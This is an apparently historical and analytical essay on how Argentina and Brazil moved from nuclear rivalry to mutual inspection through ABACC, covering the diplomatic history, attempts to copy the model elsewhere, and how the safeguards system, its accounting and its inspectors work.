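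Brazil made an offer of its own in 1984. Roberto Abdenur, an adviser to the foreign minister, suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. He presented this as a personal idea so that Brazil could disown it. The offer pleasantly surprised Argentine officials, who accepted it. Brazil then had to withdraw it because the foreign ministry could not get the rest of the government to agree.

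Alfonsín, Argentina's first elected president after military rule, went further. In May 1985 his foreign minister proposed a system of bilateral control over nuclear activities in both countries, independent of the IAEA but credible to it. Alfonsín wanted to reassure the world without joining the NPT, and to give his country's unsafeguarded plants some legitimacy.

Brazil's reasons for refusing were mostly domestic. José Sarney had become president only because Tancredo Neves, the electoral college's choice, died before taking office, and Sarney relied on the army's support. No one person was in charge of the nuclear programme. Castro Neves, by then on the staff of the National Security Council, recalled that the navy was happy to have safeguards on the air force's programme, the air force on CNEN's, and so on, but nobody wanted them on their own. The head of CNEN, Rex Nazaré Alves, thought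 Brazil should first decide who was in charge. The objection was convenient but also sensible, because inspectors need someone who can order every plant to admit them.

In 1986 Alfonsín's government again proposed a regional organisation, reviving the name SUDATOM. A former Brazilian military minister had claimed Brazil would have a bomb by 1990, which gave the Argentines one reason to hurry. They also hoped mutual inspections would let both countries accept the Treaty of Tlatelolco in full. The proposal left open whether inspections would be regular or occasional. Sarney, still constrained by the military, left the matter to his successor.

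These failures made inspection a familiar idea, and the experts' first plan in 1990 was much like what Findley and Alfonsín had proposed. But it is hard to show that anyone needed to hear the idea in 1974 or 1977 to think of it in 1990, since anyone could have copied it from Euratom.

### Presidents in the enrichment plants

Alfonsín's efforts in 1985 persuaded Brazil to talk, though not to accept inspections. When he and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu in late November, Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipu dam, and Brazilians took this as a sign that Argentina considered the old quarrel over. The two presidents then declared that their nuclear programmes were peaceful and set up a joint working group. The foreign ministries ran it, with the nuclear commissions and companies taking part, and in 1988 it became a permanent committee. Relations were warm, but the two countries did not trust each other.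 About a month before the November meeting, Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, lists some of the practical results, including joint work on reactor fuels and instruments and an agreement to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents. He also points out that until 1989 the two governments wrote about confidence in the documents they signed, and never used the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding".

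To build that confidence, Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. Alfonsín visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney saw the unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Technical advisers accompanied the presidents. Nazaré had advised Sarney against opening Brazil's plants, correctly predicting that one visit would lead to demands for more.

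Each government also told the other about its enrichment programme before announcing it publicly, Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Rubens Ricupero, the envoy who carried Sarney's news to Alfonsín, thought Brazil's success made agreement easier because neither country was behind any longer. While Brazil was catching up, its nuclear officials had seen any freeze as a way to make Argentina's lead permanent.

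Visitors with some technical knowledge can learn a lot by walking through such a plant. They can see how big the building is, roughly how many machines it holds and whether it looks finished. Power supply is another clue. Gaseous diffusion takes so much electricity that a Brazilian diplomat concluded from the power available to Pilcaniyeu that the plant could not enrich uranium on a significant scale. Visitors also meet the people who run the plant, and can telephone them later when a worrying story appears in the newspapers.

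A visitor cannot learn how much uranium has passed through the machines, how far they have enriched it or where it is now. To find out, he would need samples, weights and a list of what should be there, and neither country had given the other such a list. He also sees only what the host shows him, on the day the host chooses, and learns nothing about a plant the host has not mentioned.

Both countries knew that visits could mislead, because they had each used them to mislead Americans. Before Argentina announced Pilcaniyeu, the United States had satellite photographs of the site and sent its embassy's nuclear attaché to look. Ornstein told the Rio meeting that the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave the attaché a false tour, and that he lost his job over the failure. Brazil also misled Richard Kennedy, the American nuclear negotiator, who had heard about a centrifuge programme. His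 hosts showed him two restored German machines from the Second World War, which had never enriched anything. Kennedy told an assistant that at this rate the Brazilians would need decades, but by early 1982 Brazil had working centrifuges of its own.

Nobody has shown that Argentina and Brazil fooled each other in this way, but Argentina accepted at least one explanation it could not check. In August 1986 the newspaper Folha de São Paulo reported that Brazil's air force had drilled shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, the site where Collor later threw the lime. Brazil gave Argentina an unofficial note saying that the holes were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who ran nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said that relations were so good that "we did not ask for more". Argentina's restraint probably saved the rapprochement. But an inspectorate would have had to ask for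 more, which shows that the trust of those years had little to do with verification.

### Who or what brought them together

Historians disagree about why Argentina and Brazil came to cooperate. Four explanations are common, and each can be tested against the fact that cooperation began under military rule. Generals governed both countries when they settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement. Argentina did not have an elected president again until December 1983, and Brazil did not have a civilian president again until March 1985.

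Some give the credit to scientists and engineers. Sara Kutchesfahani argued in 2015 that networks of experts prepared the ground for ABACC and stayed in contact while their governments quarrelled. Her account fits the early dates, since Wilberg and Cosentino were talking years before the presidents. Castro Madero and Hervásio de Carvalho, the head of CNEN, knew each other from IAEA meetings, which helped in 1980. A commission of experts that Sarney appointed to review Brazil's programme endorsed the idea of joint inspections.

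Yet a president could block the scientists, as Geisel did when he stopped Cosentino's initiative with a handwritten note. The scientists were also building the secret plants, and they kept quiet about them. Ornstein, who had been a friend of Castro Madero since childhood and worked for him at CNEA, did not know that CNEA was building Pilcaniyeu until Castro Madero chose to tell him. If the scientists kept this news from a colleague that close, they were very unlikely to share it with Brazil.

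Mallea and colleagues put more weight on presidents and senior diplomats, and the personal trust between them. Figueiredo's arrival and Alfonsín's persistence are good evidence for this, and generals can trust each other as well as civilians can. However, six of the seven people at the Rio meeting were career diplomats, and the editors themselves warn that former officials tend to remember cooperation as smoother than it was. Ricupero, who worked for Sarney, said that Sarney and Alfonsín rarely wrote to each other and had trouble with each other's language. They liked and helped each other, but their friendship led to no inspections in four years.

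The return to democracy is the weakest explanation on the test, because it cannot have caused agreements made three to six years earlier. It better explains what happened next. The generals let each other's experts into Atucha, which already had IAEA safeguards, and according to Castro Neves, Brazilian technicians also visited Ezeiza after Argentina announced the plant. But both military governments hid their enrichment programmes, and civilian presidents were the ones who opened the enrichment plants to each other. Democracy was probably not necessary for cooperation, but civilian control over the armed forces mattered a lot for inspections, especially in Brazil, where the armed forces ran much of the secret programme.

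Outside pressure is the explanation that best fits the dates. After India's test, the United States tightened its supply of nuclear fuel, and in 1978 it passed a law that cut off countries without full-scope safeguards. Castro Madero pushed for the 1980 agreement because he expected other Western countries to follow the United States, and thought that open cooperation with Brazil would show that neither country had a military programme. Castro Neves said the two countries felt as if they were sitting together "on the defendants' bench".

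The American pressure that helped bring the two countries together also helped push them to build the plants they later had to inspect. Ornstein said that Argentina decided to enrich uranium because the Americans had refused to supply it, and Brazil's military began its own secret programme for similar reasons. Warren Christopher, who went to Brazil for Carter in 1977 to stop the German deal, told a Brazilian foreign minister years later that the trip had been the biggest mistake of his life.

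Foreign pressure became an argument for inspections only after the confidence built between the two countries had failed to relieve it. Carasales writes that by 1990 officials in both countries could see that visits and declarations had not satisfied anyone else. This is a notable admission, because he insists that the two countries had acted for their own security and not to please foreigners. It also explains why they moved from visits to counting nuclear material. But foreign pressure had been strong since the mid-1970s, so it cannot by itself explain why they did so in 1990.

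### Ready by 1988, ordered in 1990

People who stress speed have a good argument that, despite all this history, inspections were held up by the lack of an order from two presidents willing and able to give one. By November 1988 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil had seen each other's most sensitive plants, and a permanent committee was meeting. If preparation was what mattered, an inspectorate should have followed, but 20 months passed before anyone asked the experts to write common rules. Menem took office in July 1989 and declared his support for nuclear cooperation, but no order to build an inspection system came while Sarney remained in power. Collor replaced Sarney in March 1990, and the request came in July.

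That seems right but incomplete. The experts could carry out the order in four months only because others had already removed several obstacles, which in some cases had taken years.

The dam dispute had to end first, at least while Brazil's presidents made this a condition. The two governments also had to admit that their enrichment plants existed, because they could not list secret plants for inspectors. Argentina did this in 1983 and Brazil in 1987 and 1988. Brazil then needed a president who could overrule the armed forces. Sarney could not, or did not dare to, while Collor had won a direct election and was willing to shut down the military's secret programme. Both countries also needed people who could keep and audit nuclear accounts, though they had such people more because of their IAEA agreements than because of their dealings with each other.

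The other steps look less essential. SUDATOM and Findley's plan came first but changed little. The uranium loan and the reactor parts were ordinary business. Argentina was grateful for Brazil's help in 1982, but Brazil was the country that kept refusing inspections. The presidential visits are the hardest to judge. They made it awkward for either government to close its plants to the other again, and they gave Sarney a way to move forward without confronting the army. They probably saved Menem and Collor some time, but the two presidents might have succeeded without them.

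The preparation also took far less than two decades of actual work. Sixteen years passed between Cosentino's invitation in June 1974 and the request in July 1990. For more than five of those years Brazil was waiting for the dam settlement, and for another five it was not ready to accept Alfonsín's proposal for inspections. The working group did useful work in the later period, but for most of those ten years the main obstacle was a Brazilian veto. Two governments without such a veto could probably prepare much faster, if each was willing to tell the other what it had built.

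## The case that Argentina and Brazil were an unusually easy pair

A government's willingness to show a rival what it has built depends partly on how much it fears that rival. Sceptics think Argentina and Brazil feared each other too little for their example to help countries with real enemies. Their best evidence comes from the meeting of retired officials that Mallea and colleagues held in Rio de Janeiro in 2012. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run it, described the two countries' relationship as "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry".

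*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) describes a long-running disagreement among scholars about how much the two countries feared each other. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan saw a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other and so gives the other more reason to arm. Doyle, Wrobel and others thought that security fears never dominated the relationship, even though the two armies had plans for a war with each other. On the first view, ABACC shows that frightened rivals can learn to inspect each other, but on the second it shows this only for uneasy neighbours.

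### What the retired officials could know

Before the meeting, the organisers spent several months in Argentine, Brazilian and American archives, and gave the participants about 200 pages of documents, press cuttings and dates. They wanted people who could disagree with one another, and avoided eminent figures the others might defer to. They invited nine, but two Argentines dropped out at the last minute. A third Argentine, the former foreign minister Oscar Camilión, took part by video from Buenos Aires. During the sessions the researchers sent the moderator questions electronically, which helped him challenge answers that the documents contradicted. They also asked what each government would have done if events had gone differently.

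This method is good at recovering how officials understood each other's behaviour, which they did not always write down. But it is limited to what the participants knew, and none of them came from the Brazilian army or air force, whose projects were the most worrying. The participants also had a motive for playing down old fears because, as the editors point out, both countries use the story of successful cooperation to resist foreign pressure on their nuclear industries.

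Memories of the shafts that Brazil's air force drilled at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, seem to have softened with time. At a workshop in Israel in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries. In 2012 Ornstein, of Argentina's CNEA, remembered only "some bewilderment". Documents from the time are better evidence than either recollection, and they support the calmer one. Spektor writes that senior Brazilian officials considered that Argentina might one day develop an explosive, but that the documents show no urgency or fear.

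### Shafts, hidden plants and talk of a bomb

The shafts are still hard to reconcile with the view that the rivalry was never nuclear. According to nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), the air force began to study the rock and groundwater at Cachimbo in 1981, then drilled two or three holes. The one that Collor made famous in 1990 was four feet wide and 1,050 feet (320 metres) deep. American newspapers reported that he had stopped a secret plan to build a bomb.

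Brazilians who had been in or near the nuclear programme at the time told Hibbs that Collor's officials had found the shafts useless for a nuclear test. The shafts weren't vertical, had water at the bottom, and had no cables installed. One former official called them a hoax by officers who wanted money for nuclear projects and had to show progress. A government adviser, however, said there had been a secret project at a very preliminary stage. Collor had reason to make the shafts look sinister, because he wanted to bring the armed forces under control and impress foreign governments.

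This probably rules out an imminent test, but not the hope of holding one some day, since water can seep into a shaft after drilling and a crew can add cables later. Hibbs's sources agreed that some army and air force officers wanted to be able to set off "peaceful" explosions, though no Brazilian government ever approved it.

Hibbs also reports that the shafts were unsuitable for storing nuclear waste, the purpose Brazil had given Argentina in 1986. Argentina had therefore accepted an explanation that was probably false. This supports the sceptics' case, because a government that feared a Brazilian bomb would hardly have settled for an unofficial note.

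The hidden enrichment plants are better evidence of a nuclear rivalry. Castro Neves told the Rio meeting that Argentina's 1983 announcement surprised Brazil, and Folha de São Paulo reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. Brazil's nuclear establishment responded by working harder on its own centrifuges. An article in Nuclear Engineering International also describes an intense rivalry in the late 1960s and early 1970s, especially over nuclear matters.

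Yet Spektor found that Brazil's leaders did not think Argentina's progress threatening enough to need a targeted response. The most likely explanation is that the two countries were competing for technology and prestige rather than weapons. Brazilian officials also thought the Pilcaniyeu plant was too small to matter. Mallea and colleagues admit they don't know how Brazil would have reacted to an industrial-scale plant.

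Ministers sometimes talked openly about a bomb. Doyle notes that Brazil's navy minister said in 1981 that the country could build one, and that the army minister was reported in 1985 to favour doing so. Argentine leaders made similar remarks. Mallea and colleagues think that when Brazilian officers called for a bomb, they were mostly fighting President Sarney for influence. That seems right for 1985, when Sarney had just taken office, but it cannot explain the 1981 statement, made when a general was president. The navy minister said only that Brazil could build a bomb, though, and the navy was the service that argued against having one.

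Neither Argentina nor Brazil seems to have expected the other to build a nuclear device first. When Argentine officers discussed the uses of nuclear weapons after the defeat of 1982, they were thinking of the Falklands, and so of Britain. The United States still took the danger seriously. An American intelligence estimate from September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *How Argentina and Brazil Stepped Back from a Nuclear Race* (2015), warned that if one country built a device, the other might hurry to get weapons of its own.

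### Why the two countries stayed calm

Neither country had nuclear weapons, which made inspection much simpler. Inspectors did not have to establish how many bombs a government had built, or whether it had hidden some. The two programmes were also roughly equally advanced by 1987.

Argentina had enemies more urgent than Brazil. It came close to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982. By 1984, according to Spektor, Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely opponent in a regional war.

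Both governments were also angry with the same outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that met in secret from the mid-1970s, restricted what Argentina and Brazil could buy. Each tried to win a seat in it or weaken it, which required them to exchange information and agree on positions. The United States also suspected that Brazil's space rockets had a military use, but Argentina, which had its own missile programme, sided with Brazil against foreign controls.

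In Brazil, the officers who wanted a bomb lost the dispute over funding to the navy's submarine project. This made Brazil's intentions less alarming, but the navy also had the centrifuges, so Argentina could not have relied on the navy's preferences alone.

A leaked American cable from 2009, quoted by Spektor, suggests that Argentina had little fear of Brazil by then. Argentine officials said that if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapon, Argentina would respond with some advanced peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. They had an obvious reason to reassure American diplomats, but Pakistani officials would be unlikely to suggest a similar response to an Indian bomb.

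The Rio finding is therefore true only in a narrower form. Argentina and Brazil competed over nuclear technology, and some officers wanted a bomb, but neither government thought the other was about to build one. This makes ABACC a weaker test of inspection between enemies than it first appears. If Argentina was not very worried about Brazil, a large part of the inspectors' job was to reassure other countries.

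### Attempts to copy ABACC

In December 2014 Dunlap interviewed ABACC's two directors of planning and evaluation, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina. They named three conditions that made the agency possible: compatible technical systems, confidence between the two countries' politicians and armed forces, and a willingness to accept an inspectorate's strict demands.

Peixoto thought that parts of the system could work elsewhere, even in the Middle East. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful, because in South America trust had begun among nuclear engineers and technicians and only later reached the presidents. Peixoto also had a technical reservation. He said that politicians could decide to create an agency only after working groups had begun making the two countries' systems compatible in the mid-1980s.

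The technical condition is probably less demanding than Peixoto suggests, since the experts merged the two sets of rules only after their governments asked them to in 1990. Accepting inspectors is largely what success means here, so willingness to accept them is hardly a separate condition. The remaining condition, confidence, is the one other pairs of rivals most obviously lack. In an interview for *Nuclear Safeguards System an Example for the World* (Valente, 2010), ABACC's Argentine Secretary, Antonio Oliveira, recommended the model to the Middle East, the two Koreas, and India and Pakistan, but he also said that it worked well because relations were very good: "We have no conflicts."

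In August 1991, before ABACC had opened its office, the Wisconsin Project reported that Pakistan had hailed the Argentine-Brazilian accord as a possible model for talks with India, and that Israel was also interested.

#### Israel and its neighbours

Marzo gave his talk at a workshop on 16 May 1996 at Nahal Soreq, the site of a nuclear research centre in Israel. The programme, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Argentina and Brazil* (1996), includes the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission and the defence ministry's head of arms control, so ABACC had the attention of senior Israeli officials. Marzo pointed out that Israel had the older kind of safeguards agreement, as Argentina and Brazil had when they began.

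Several questions concerned hidden activities. In the Institute for Science and International Security's transcript, *ABACC*, someone asked whether the agency could investigate a suspicious press report. Marzo could not point to an article of the agreement that gave it that right. He was sure it would get access if it had a good reason, because a refusal would cause a serious political problem. He also thought a secret project would soon come out, because the nuclear specialists in the two countries all knew one another. But he did not know what would happen if relations turned bad, the situation that mattered most for Israel, which had fought several of its neighbours.

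The Institute for Science and International Security's *Argentina and Brazil* (1997) contains the transcripts of a matching seminar held in Cairo in October 1997. Neither meeting led to a joint inspectorate.

The main obstacle to a similar agreement in the Middle East was that Israel was the only country in the region with nuclear weapons, as Cohen (1995) noted. An agreement like ABACC's would have required Israel to give up its arsenal, which Fitzpatrick (2018), in *Towards a more secure and WMD free Middle East*, calls its "nuclear insurance policy", while its neighbours had no bombs to give up. Israelis answer that they cannot trust their neighbours' promises. Landau and Stein (2017), in *Where do we go from here*, point to Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran as countries that broke commitments on weapons of mass destruction. A two-country agency would also have suited the region poorly, because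 Israeli inspectors in Egypt, for example, would have learned nothing about Iran.

Diplomats have mostly worked instead on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction for the whole region. They held five rounds of talks between October 2013 and June 2014, which *The Consultations in Glion and Geneva* (Issacharoff, 2023) describes from the Israeli side. The talks then stopped, although Issacharoff says Israel was willing to continue. More recently, Moutadayene names disagreement over who would have the authority to verify a zone as one of the remaining obstacles.

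#### The two Koreas

North and South Korea came closest to following Argentina and Brazil. In January 1992 they signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and promising mutual inspections through a joint commission. The commission met repeatedly over the following year, but the two sides could not agree on how intrusive the inspections should be or which military sites to include. No inspection took place, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

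Of the two Koreas, ABACC has dealt only with the South, signing an agreement with its nuclear control institute in 2006 to exchange technical information and arrange short visits. Dunlap thinks a two-country agency is unlikely now because only the North has nuclear weapons and it has shown no interest in such an agency. That explains the present situation well, but not the failure in 1992, when nobody knew of a North Korean bomb. The two governments failed then because neither would accept the inspections the other wanted.

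#### India and Pakistan

Dunlap is a little more hopeful about India and Pakistan, since both have nuclear weapons and neither would have to disarm alone. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of nuclear installations, under an agreement not to attack those sites. Argentina and Brazil also began by swapping lists, but they sent inspectors almost at once, which India and Pakistan have never done. Dunlap considers their unwillingness to accept regular inspections the biggest obstacle.

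Another difficulty is that India and Pakistan both make nuclear weapons. A joint agency could inspect their civilian plants, or perhaps check a limit on bomb material, but unless both countries disarmed it could not do ABACC's job of verifying that no nuclear material is diverted to weapons.

### Whether anyone could copy it

No other pair of countries has set up its own nuclear inspectorate since 1991. The table compares Argentina and Brazil with the pairs that people most often suggest.

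| Pair | Nuclear weapons | In the NPT | Furthest step towards mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | Neither | Neither | Joint agency |
| Israel and its neighbours | Israel | The neighbours | Talks about a regional zone |
| The two Koreas, 1992 | Neither, as far as anyone knew | Both | Joint commission, but no inspections |
| The two Koreas now | North | South | None |
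| India and Pakistan | Both | Neither | Yearly exchange of lists |

Very few countries have had much reason to set up an agency like ABACC, so the lack of other examples does not show that only Argentina and Brazil could do it. In 1991 a two-country agency made most sense for neighbours that both had sensitive plants outside full-scope safeguards. Argentina and Brazil fitted that description, and so did India and Pakistan, but it is hard to think of a third pair. India and Pakistan never made a serious attempt, and even one success in two attempts would not prove much either way.

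Most other countries had already joined the NPT, so the IAEA was responsible for inspecting them. Peixoto and Fernández Moreno also told Dunlap that many governments are more comfortable joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone than accepting a strict inspectorate, and 114 countries belong to such zones. For these governments, a second inspectorate would add expense (ABACC costs about $5 million a year) but little reassurance. Inspecting each other was not enough even for Argentina and Brazil, because, according to Doyle, the United States, Canada and Germany would not lift their export controls until the IAEA was more closely involved.

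This lack of demand explains most of the world, but not the hard cases. Unequal arsenals explain the Middle East and Korea today well, but not why India and Pakistan have not gone beyond exchanging lists, or why the Koreas failed in 1992. Fear and hostility fit all of these cases. Most participants in the 1998 workshop that Doyle summarised thought along these lines. They doubted that the South American lessons would work elsewhere, because Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives for wanting a bomb. But fear is hard to measure separately from the result, since any two countries that fail to agree will look more hostile in hindsight.

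Parts of ABACC's work have been easier to use elsewhere. Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* describes a safer way to sample uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. American and IAEA laboratories are testing the method for wider use. A technique like this does not depend on good relations between neighbours.

The sceptics are probably right that two frightened governments would find it harder to agree to an agency like ABACC, but such governments can still inspect each other. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, although each country had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. They had no joint agency and checked only a limited class of missiles at agreed sites, whereas Argentina and Brazil opened their whole nuclear programmes.

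## Whether two states can reliably inspect each other

The American and Soviet inspectors who visited missile sites worked directly for their own governments. In 1990 Argentine and Brazilian experts planned a similar arrangement, with Brazil's CNEN inspecting Argentina and Argentina's CNEA inspecting Brazil. By July 1991 the two governments had chosen a joint agency instead, largely because of what might happen after an inspector found something wrong.

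Most mistakes in nuclear accounts are innocent, such as weighing a drum twice or entering a shipment under the wrong month. But if CNEN's staff had raised such a mistake, it would have looked like an accusation by Brazil. In a joint agency, an Argentine and a Brazilian official can look into a discrepancy together before either government has to take a position on it. Participants compared ABACC to a "verification cotton" between crystals, the packing that keeps two pieces of glass from breaking each other, a phrase that the *Verification cotton* study uses as its title.

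Marzo said in his 1996 talk, which ISIS transcribed, that the first aim was to create an organisation much like Euratom. By his account, Euratom deals directly with plant operators, with no national inspectorate in between. Argentina and Brazil kept their national authorities, so an Argentine plant reports to the Argentine authority, which reports to ABACC. Marzo said this arrangement was complicated but worked.

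It also made each national authority responsible both for its own country's accounts and for supplying the inspectors, laboratories and technical help that ABACC needs to check the other country. Marzo and colleagues described this dual role as completely new in safeguards, and admitted that it caused "continuous discussions and adjustments".

### What the two countries promised

In the Bilateral Agreement, Argentina and Brazil promise to use the nuclear material and plants under their control only for peaceful purposes. Neither may test, make, acquire, store or deploy a nuclear weapon, and each must stop anyone else from doing so on its territory.

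The negotiators also avoided having to settle the old argument about "peaceful" nuclear explosions. The agreement bans every nuclear explosive for as long as nobody can technically distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon. Both countries could therefore give up peaceful explosions without renouncing the right to them, which they had defended since the 1960s.

Finally, each country places all nuclear material in all its nuclear activities under the Common System. This goes further than the standard full-scope agreement, which covers only peaceful activities. Marzo stressed that the Bilateral Agreement lets the armed forces do nuclear work, provided they do not make explosives and ABACC can inspect the work. ABACC's inspectors therefore had to work on a Brazilian naval base that held military secrets unrelated to their inspections.

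### How the Common System works

The Common System has General Procedures, which apply in both countries, and a manual for each type of plant. It starts with two declarations: the operator fills in a questionnaire about the plant's design, and the country sends ABACC a list of its nuclear material.

The national authority then sends regular reports. According to NTI, one kind lists everything that entered or left the inventory over a period such as a month. Another summarizes a longer period, such as a year, and includes the results of a physical count. The countries also tell ABACC in advance about international transfers.

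Under the General Procedures, how often ABACC inspects a plant depends on the type and amount of material there, how long the material would take to convert for use in a weapon, how well the operator measures it, and what other plants the country has. Other plants matter because spent fuel is more worrying in a country that can also reprocess it. Marzo preferred these rules to the IAEA's practice, which he thought arbitrary. Fixed rules protect an operator from harassment, but they also make visits easier to predict, which is a good reason to carry out some inspections without warning.

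For each visit, the Secretariat picks inspectors from the country that is not being inspected. Besides the usual work of auditing records, counting items and checking the facility's design, the inspectors use portable instruments to measure nuclear material without opening its container.

Unannounced inspections of Brazil's naval enrichment plant began in early 1995. The operator could delay the inspectors by at most two hours, and they could go ahead even if nobody from the national authority had arrived. ABACC also had to hide the date from its own Brazilian staff. Biaggio, the Argentine planning officer, would tell Marzo only that he planned an inspection within the next four weeks, and Marzo heard nothing more until it was over. Argentines need no visa to enter Brazil, so consular staff could not reveal the date.

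Between visits, ABACC relies on seals and cameras. Before using a metal seal, its staff photograph the seal's individual markings. An inspector later brings the seal back to Rio de Janeiro, where staff cut it open and compare the markings with the photograph. To open a container secretly, someone would have to copy the seal closely enough to pass this comparison. At four nuclear power stations, surveillance equipment sends data on its own condition to ABACC's headquarters, so technicians can repair a fault before it leaves a long gap in the record.

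Inspectors send samples from Argentine plants to laboratories in Brazil, and samples from Brazilian plants to laboratories in Argentina, so neither country produces the final measurements of its own uranium. The laboratories measure how much uranium a sample contains and how much of it is uranium-235. Both figures matter because an operator could replace enriched uranium with the same weight of natural uranium, and weighing would not reveal the swap. Marzo complained that moving samples around South America was difficult and expensive.

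The inspectors make a first evaluation while they are still at the plant. "We don't want robot inspectors, who only fill out the forms", Marzo said. Staff at headquarters then calculate the material balance and compare the amount one plant reported shipping with the amount the next reported receiving. If the Secretariat finds a discrepancy, it must tell the Commission, which must call on the country concerned to correct it. The system also allows special inspections for serious discrepancies.

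Everything so far concerns declared material, but ABACC has sometimes gone further than the rules required. Once Argentina stopped building its reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires, it had no duty to report on the site, because the plant held no nuclear material. ABACC asked to see it anyway. Argentina agreed, and the inspectors found that work had stopped and parts of the plant were already dismantled. Marzo thought this kind of access was much easier to get from a neighbour than through an international body. He may have been right, but a government with something to hide could have refused the request without breaking any rule.

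### When two kilograms are missing

The calculation at the centre of the system is simple. Suppose that a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 120, ships 110, and measures 508 at the end of the year. (The figures are invented.) The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then:

MUF = 500 + 120 − 110 − 508 = 2 kilograms

Whether 2 kilograms matters depends on how well the plant measures. Suppose each of the four figures has the same typical percentage error, and that the errors are independent. They partly cancel out, so the way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

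typical error of the balance = percentage error × √(500² + 120² + 110² + 508²) = percentage error × 731 kilograms

The table shows the result for a plant with good measurements and one with poorer measurements. The last column uses three times the typical error as a rough threshold for a loss that inspectors could hardly attribute to chance.

| Typical error of each figure | Typical error of the balance | Chance of a gap of 2 kg or more if nothing is missing | Loss that would clearly stand out |
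|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 kg | About 1 in 300 | 2.2 kg |
| 0.5% | 3.7 kg | About 3 in 10 | 11 kg |

A gap of 2 kilograms would be a reason to measure everything again at the first plant, but an ordinary result at the second. If the material were natural uranium, the gap would hardly matter at either plant. But if it were plutonium, someone could take 8 kilograms, a significant quantity, from the second plant without the loss clearly standing out in the accounts. So inspectors also need seals and cameras, even if the bookkeeping is very good.

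They can also add up the gaps over several periods. If the second plant came up 2 kilograms short four times in a row, the total shortfall would be 8 kilograms, and measurement error alone would produce a total at least that large only about 2% of the time. The chance is that low because each period's closing stock is also the next period's opening stock, so most of the errors in between cancel out.

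An inspector who finds a 2-kilogram gap first has to establish whether the plant's measurements are accurate to within 0.1% or only 0.5%. Technicians can argue about that in good faith for weeks.

### The people who inspect

ABACC pairs an Argentine with a Brazilian in almost every post. Its Secretariat has 12 professional staff, six from each country, and 11 administrative and support staff. According to ABACC's website, an Argentine and a Brazilian share each technical department, so neither country can keep a report from the other by controlling the office that handles it.

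The Secretary and Deputy Secretary swap jobs every year, so the Secretary's job alternates between the two countries. Agustín Arbor González of Argentina signed ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) as Secretary, and Marzo signed ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). By August 2025 Arbor González was Secretary again. People can stay at the agency for a long time, and Marzo was running it more than 30 years after he helped write its rules.

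The inspectors are part-time. Each government proposes names, the Commission approves a list, and the Secretariat calls people up for particular missions. In 2024 it called up 27 of the 53 Brazilians on the list and 28 of the 47 Argentines.

When ABACC pairs a safeguards expert with a plant specialist, the expert concentrates on the books and measurements, while the specialist is better placed to notice undeclared changes, such as an extra pipe. According to Marzo and colleagues, inspecting someone else's plant also helped specialists understand what inspectors needed, and they went home and improved their own records and measurements.

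ABACC's *Annual Report 2021* and the report for 2024 show how much work the agency now does.

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 107 | 112 |
| Design information verifications | 62 | 61 |
| Inspector-days, including preparation and reports | 1,136 | 1,212 |
| Accounting reports processed | 509 | 579 |
| Audits of plants' books | 88 | 95 |
| Measurements with portable instruments | 1,545 | 1,581 |
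| Samples of nuclear material | 38 | 49 |
| Seals applied | 1,043 | 1,265 |
| ABACC's surveillance cameras | 44 | 47 |
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 4,226 | 4,655 |

The two figures for inspector-days are probably comparable, although ABACC describes them differently. The number of inspections has changed little. ABACC says it carried out its whole inspection plan in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It had about 4,050 significant quantities under safeguards at the end of that year, judging from the increase it reported for 2021. By 2025 that amount had grown by about 18%.

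Inspectors spent 543 days in the plants in 2024, 387 of them in Brazil, although Argentina had 50 of the 75 facilities. The main reason for Brazil's higher total was that its Angra 2 power station moved spent fuel into dry storage between April and September, and ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously. Brazil also had 15 of the year's 17 unannounced inspections. Equal treatment evidently means applying the same rules to both countries, even if one gets more than twice as many inspector-days.

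Without the fuel transfer, the total would have been much lower. ABACC reports that fieldwork rose by about 60% from 2023, which implies roughly 340 days in 2023, half as many as in 1995. Better cameras and seals may explain part of the fall since 1995, as may the end of the first rush of checks.

The 2024 report gives no budget. If ABACC still costs about $5 million a year, that is roughly $9,000 for each day an inspector spent in a plant in 2024. This is expensive for an inspection, but far cheaper than almost anything else two countries might do about a suspected bomb.

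### Could the two countries cheat together?

Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to ignore violations. They might both build weapons or, more plausibly, each might overlook the other's smaller violations to protect both nuclear industries from foreign criticism.

Marzo answered that inspectors take the job seriously out of national interest, because a weapon in the other country would be very bad for their own. That argument is good if only one country wants to cheat, but it fails if both do, and it is weaker between countries that do not fear each other much. By 1991 Argentina and Brazil seem to have worried less about each other than about foreign suppliers and the United States, so they shared an interest in a clean report.

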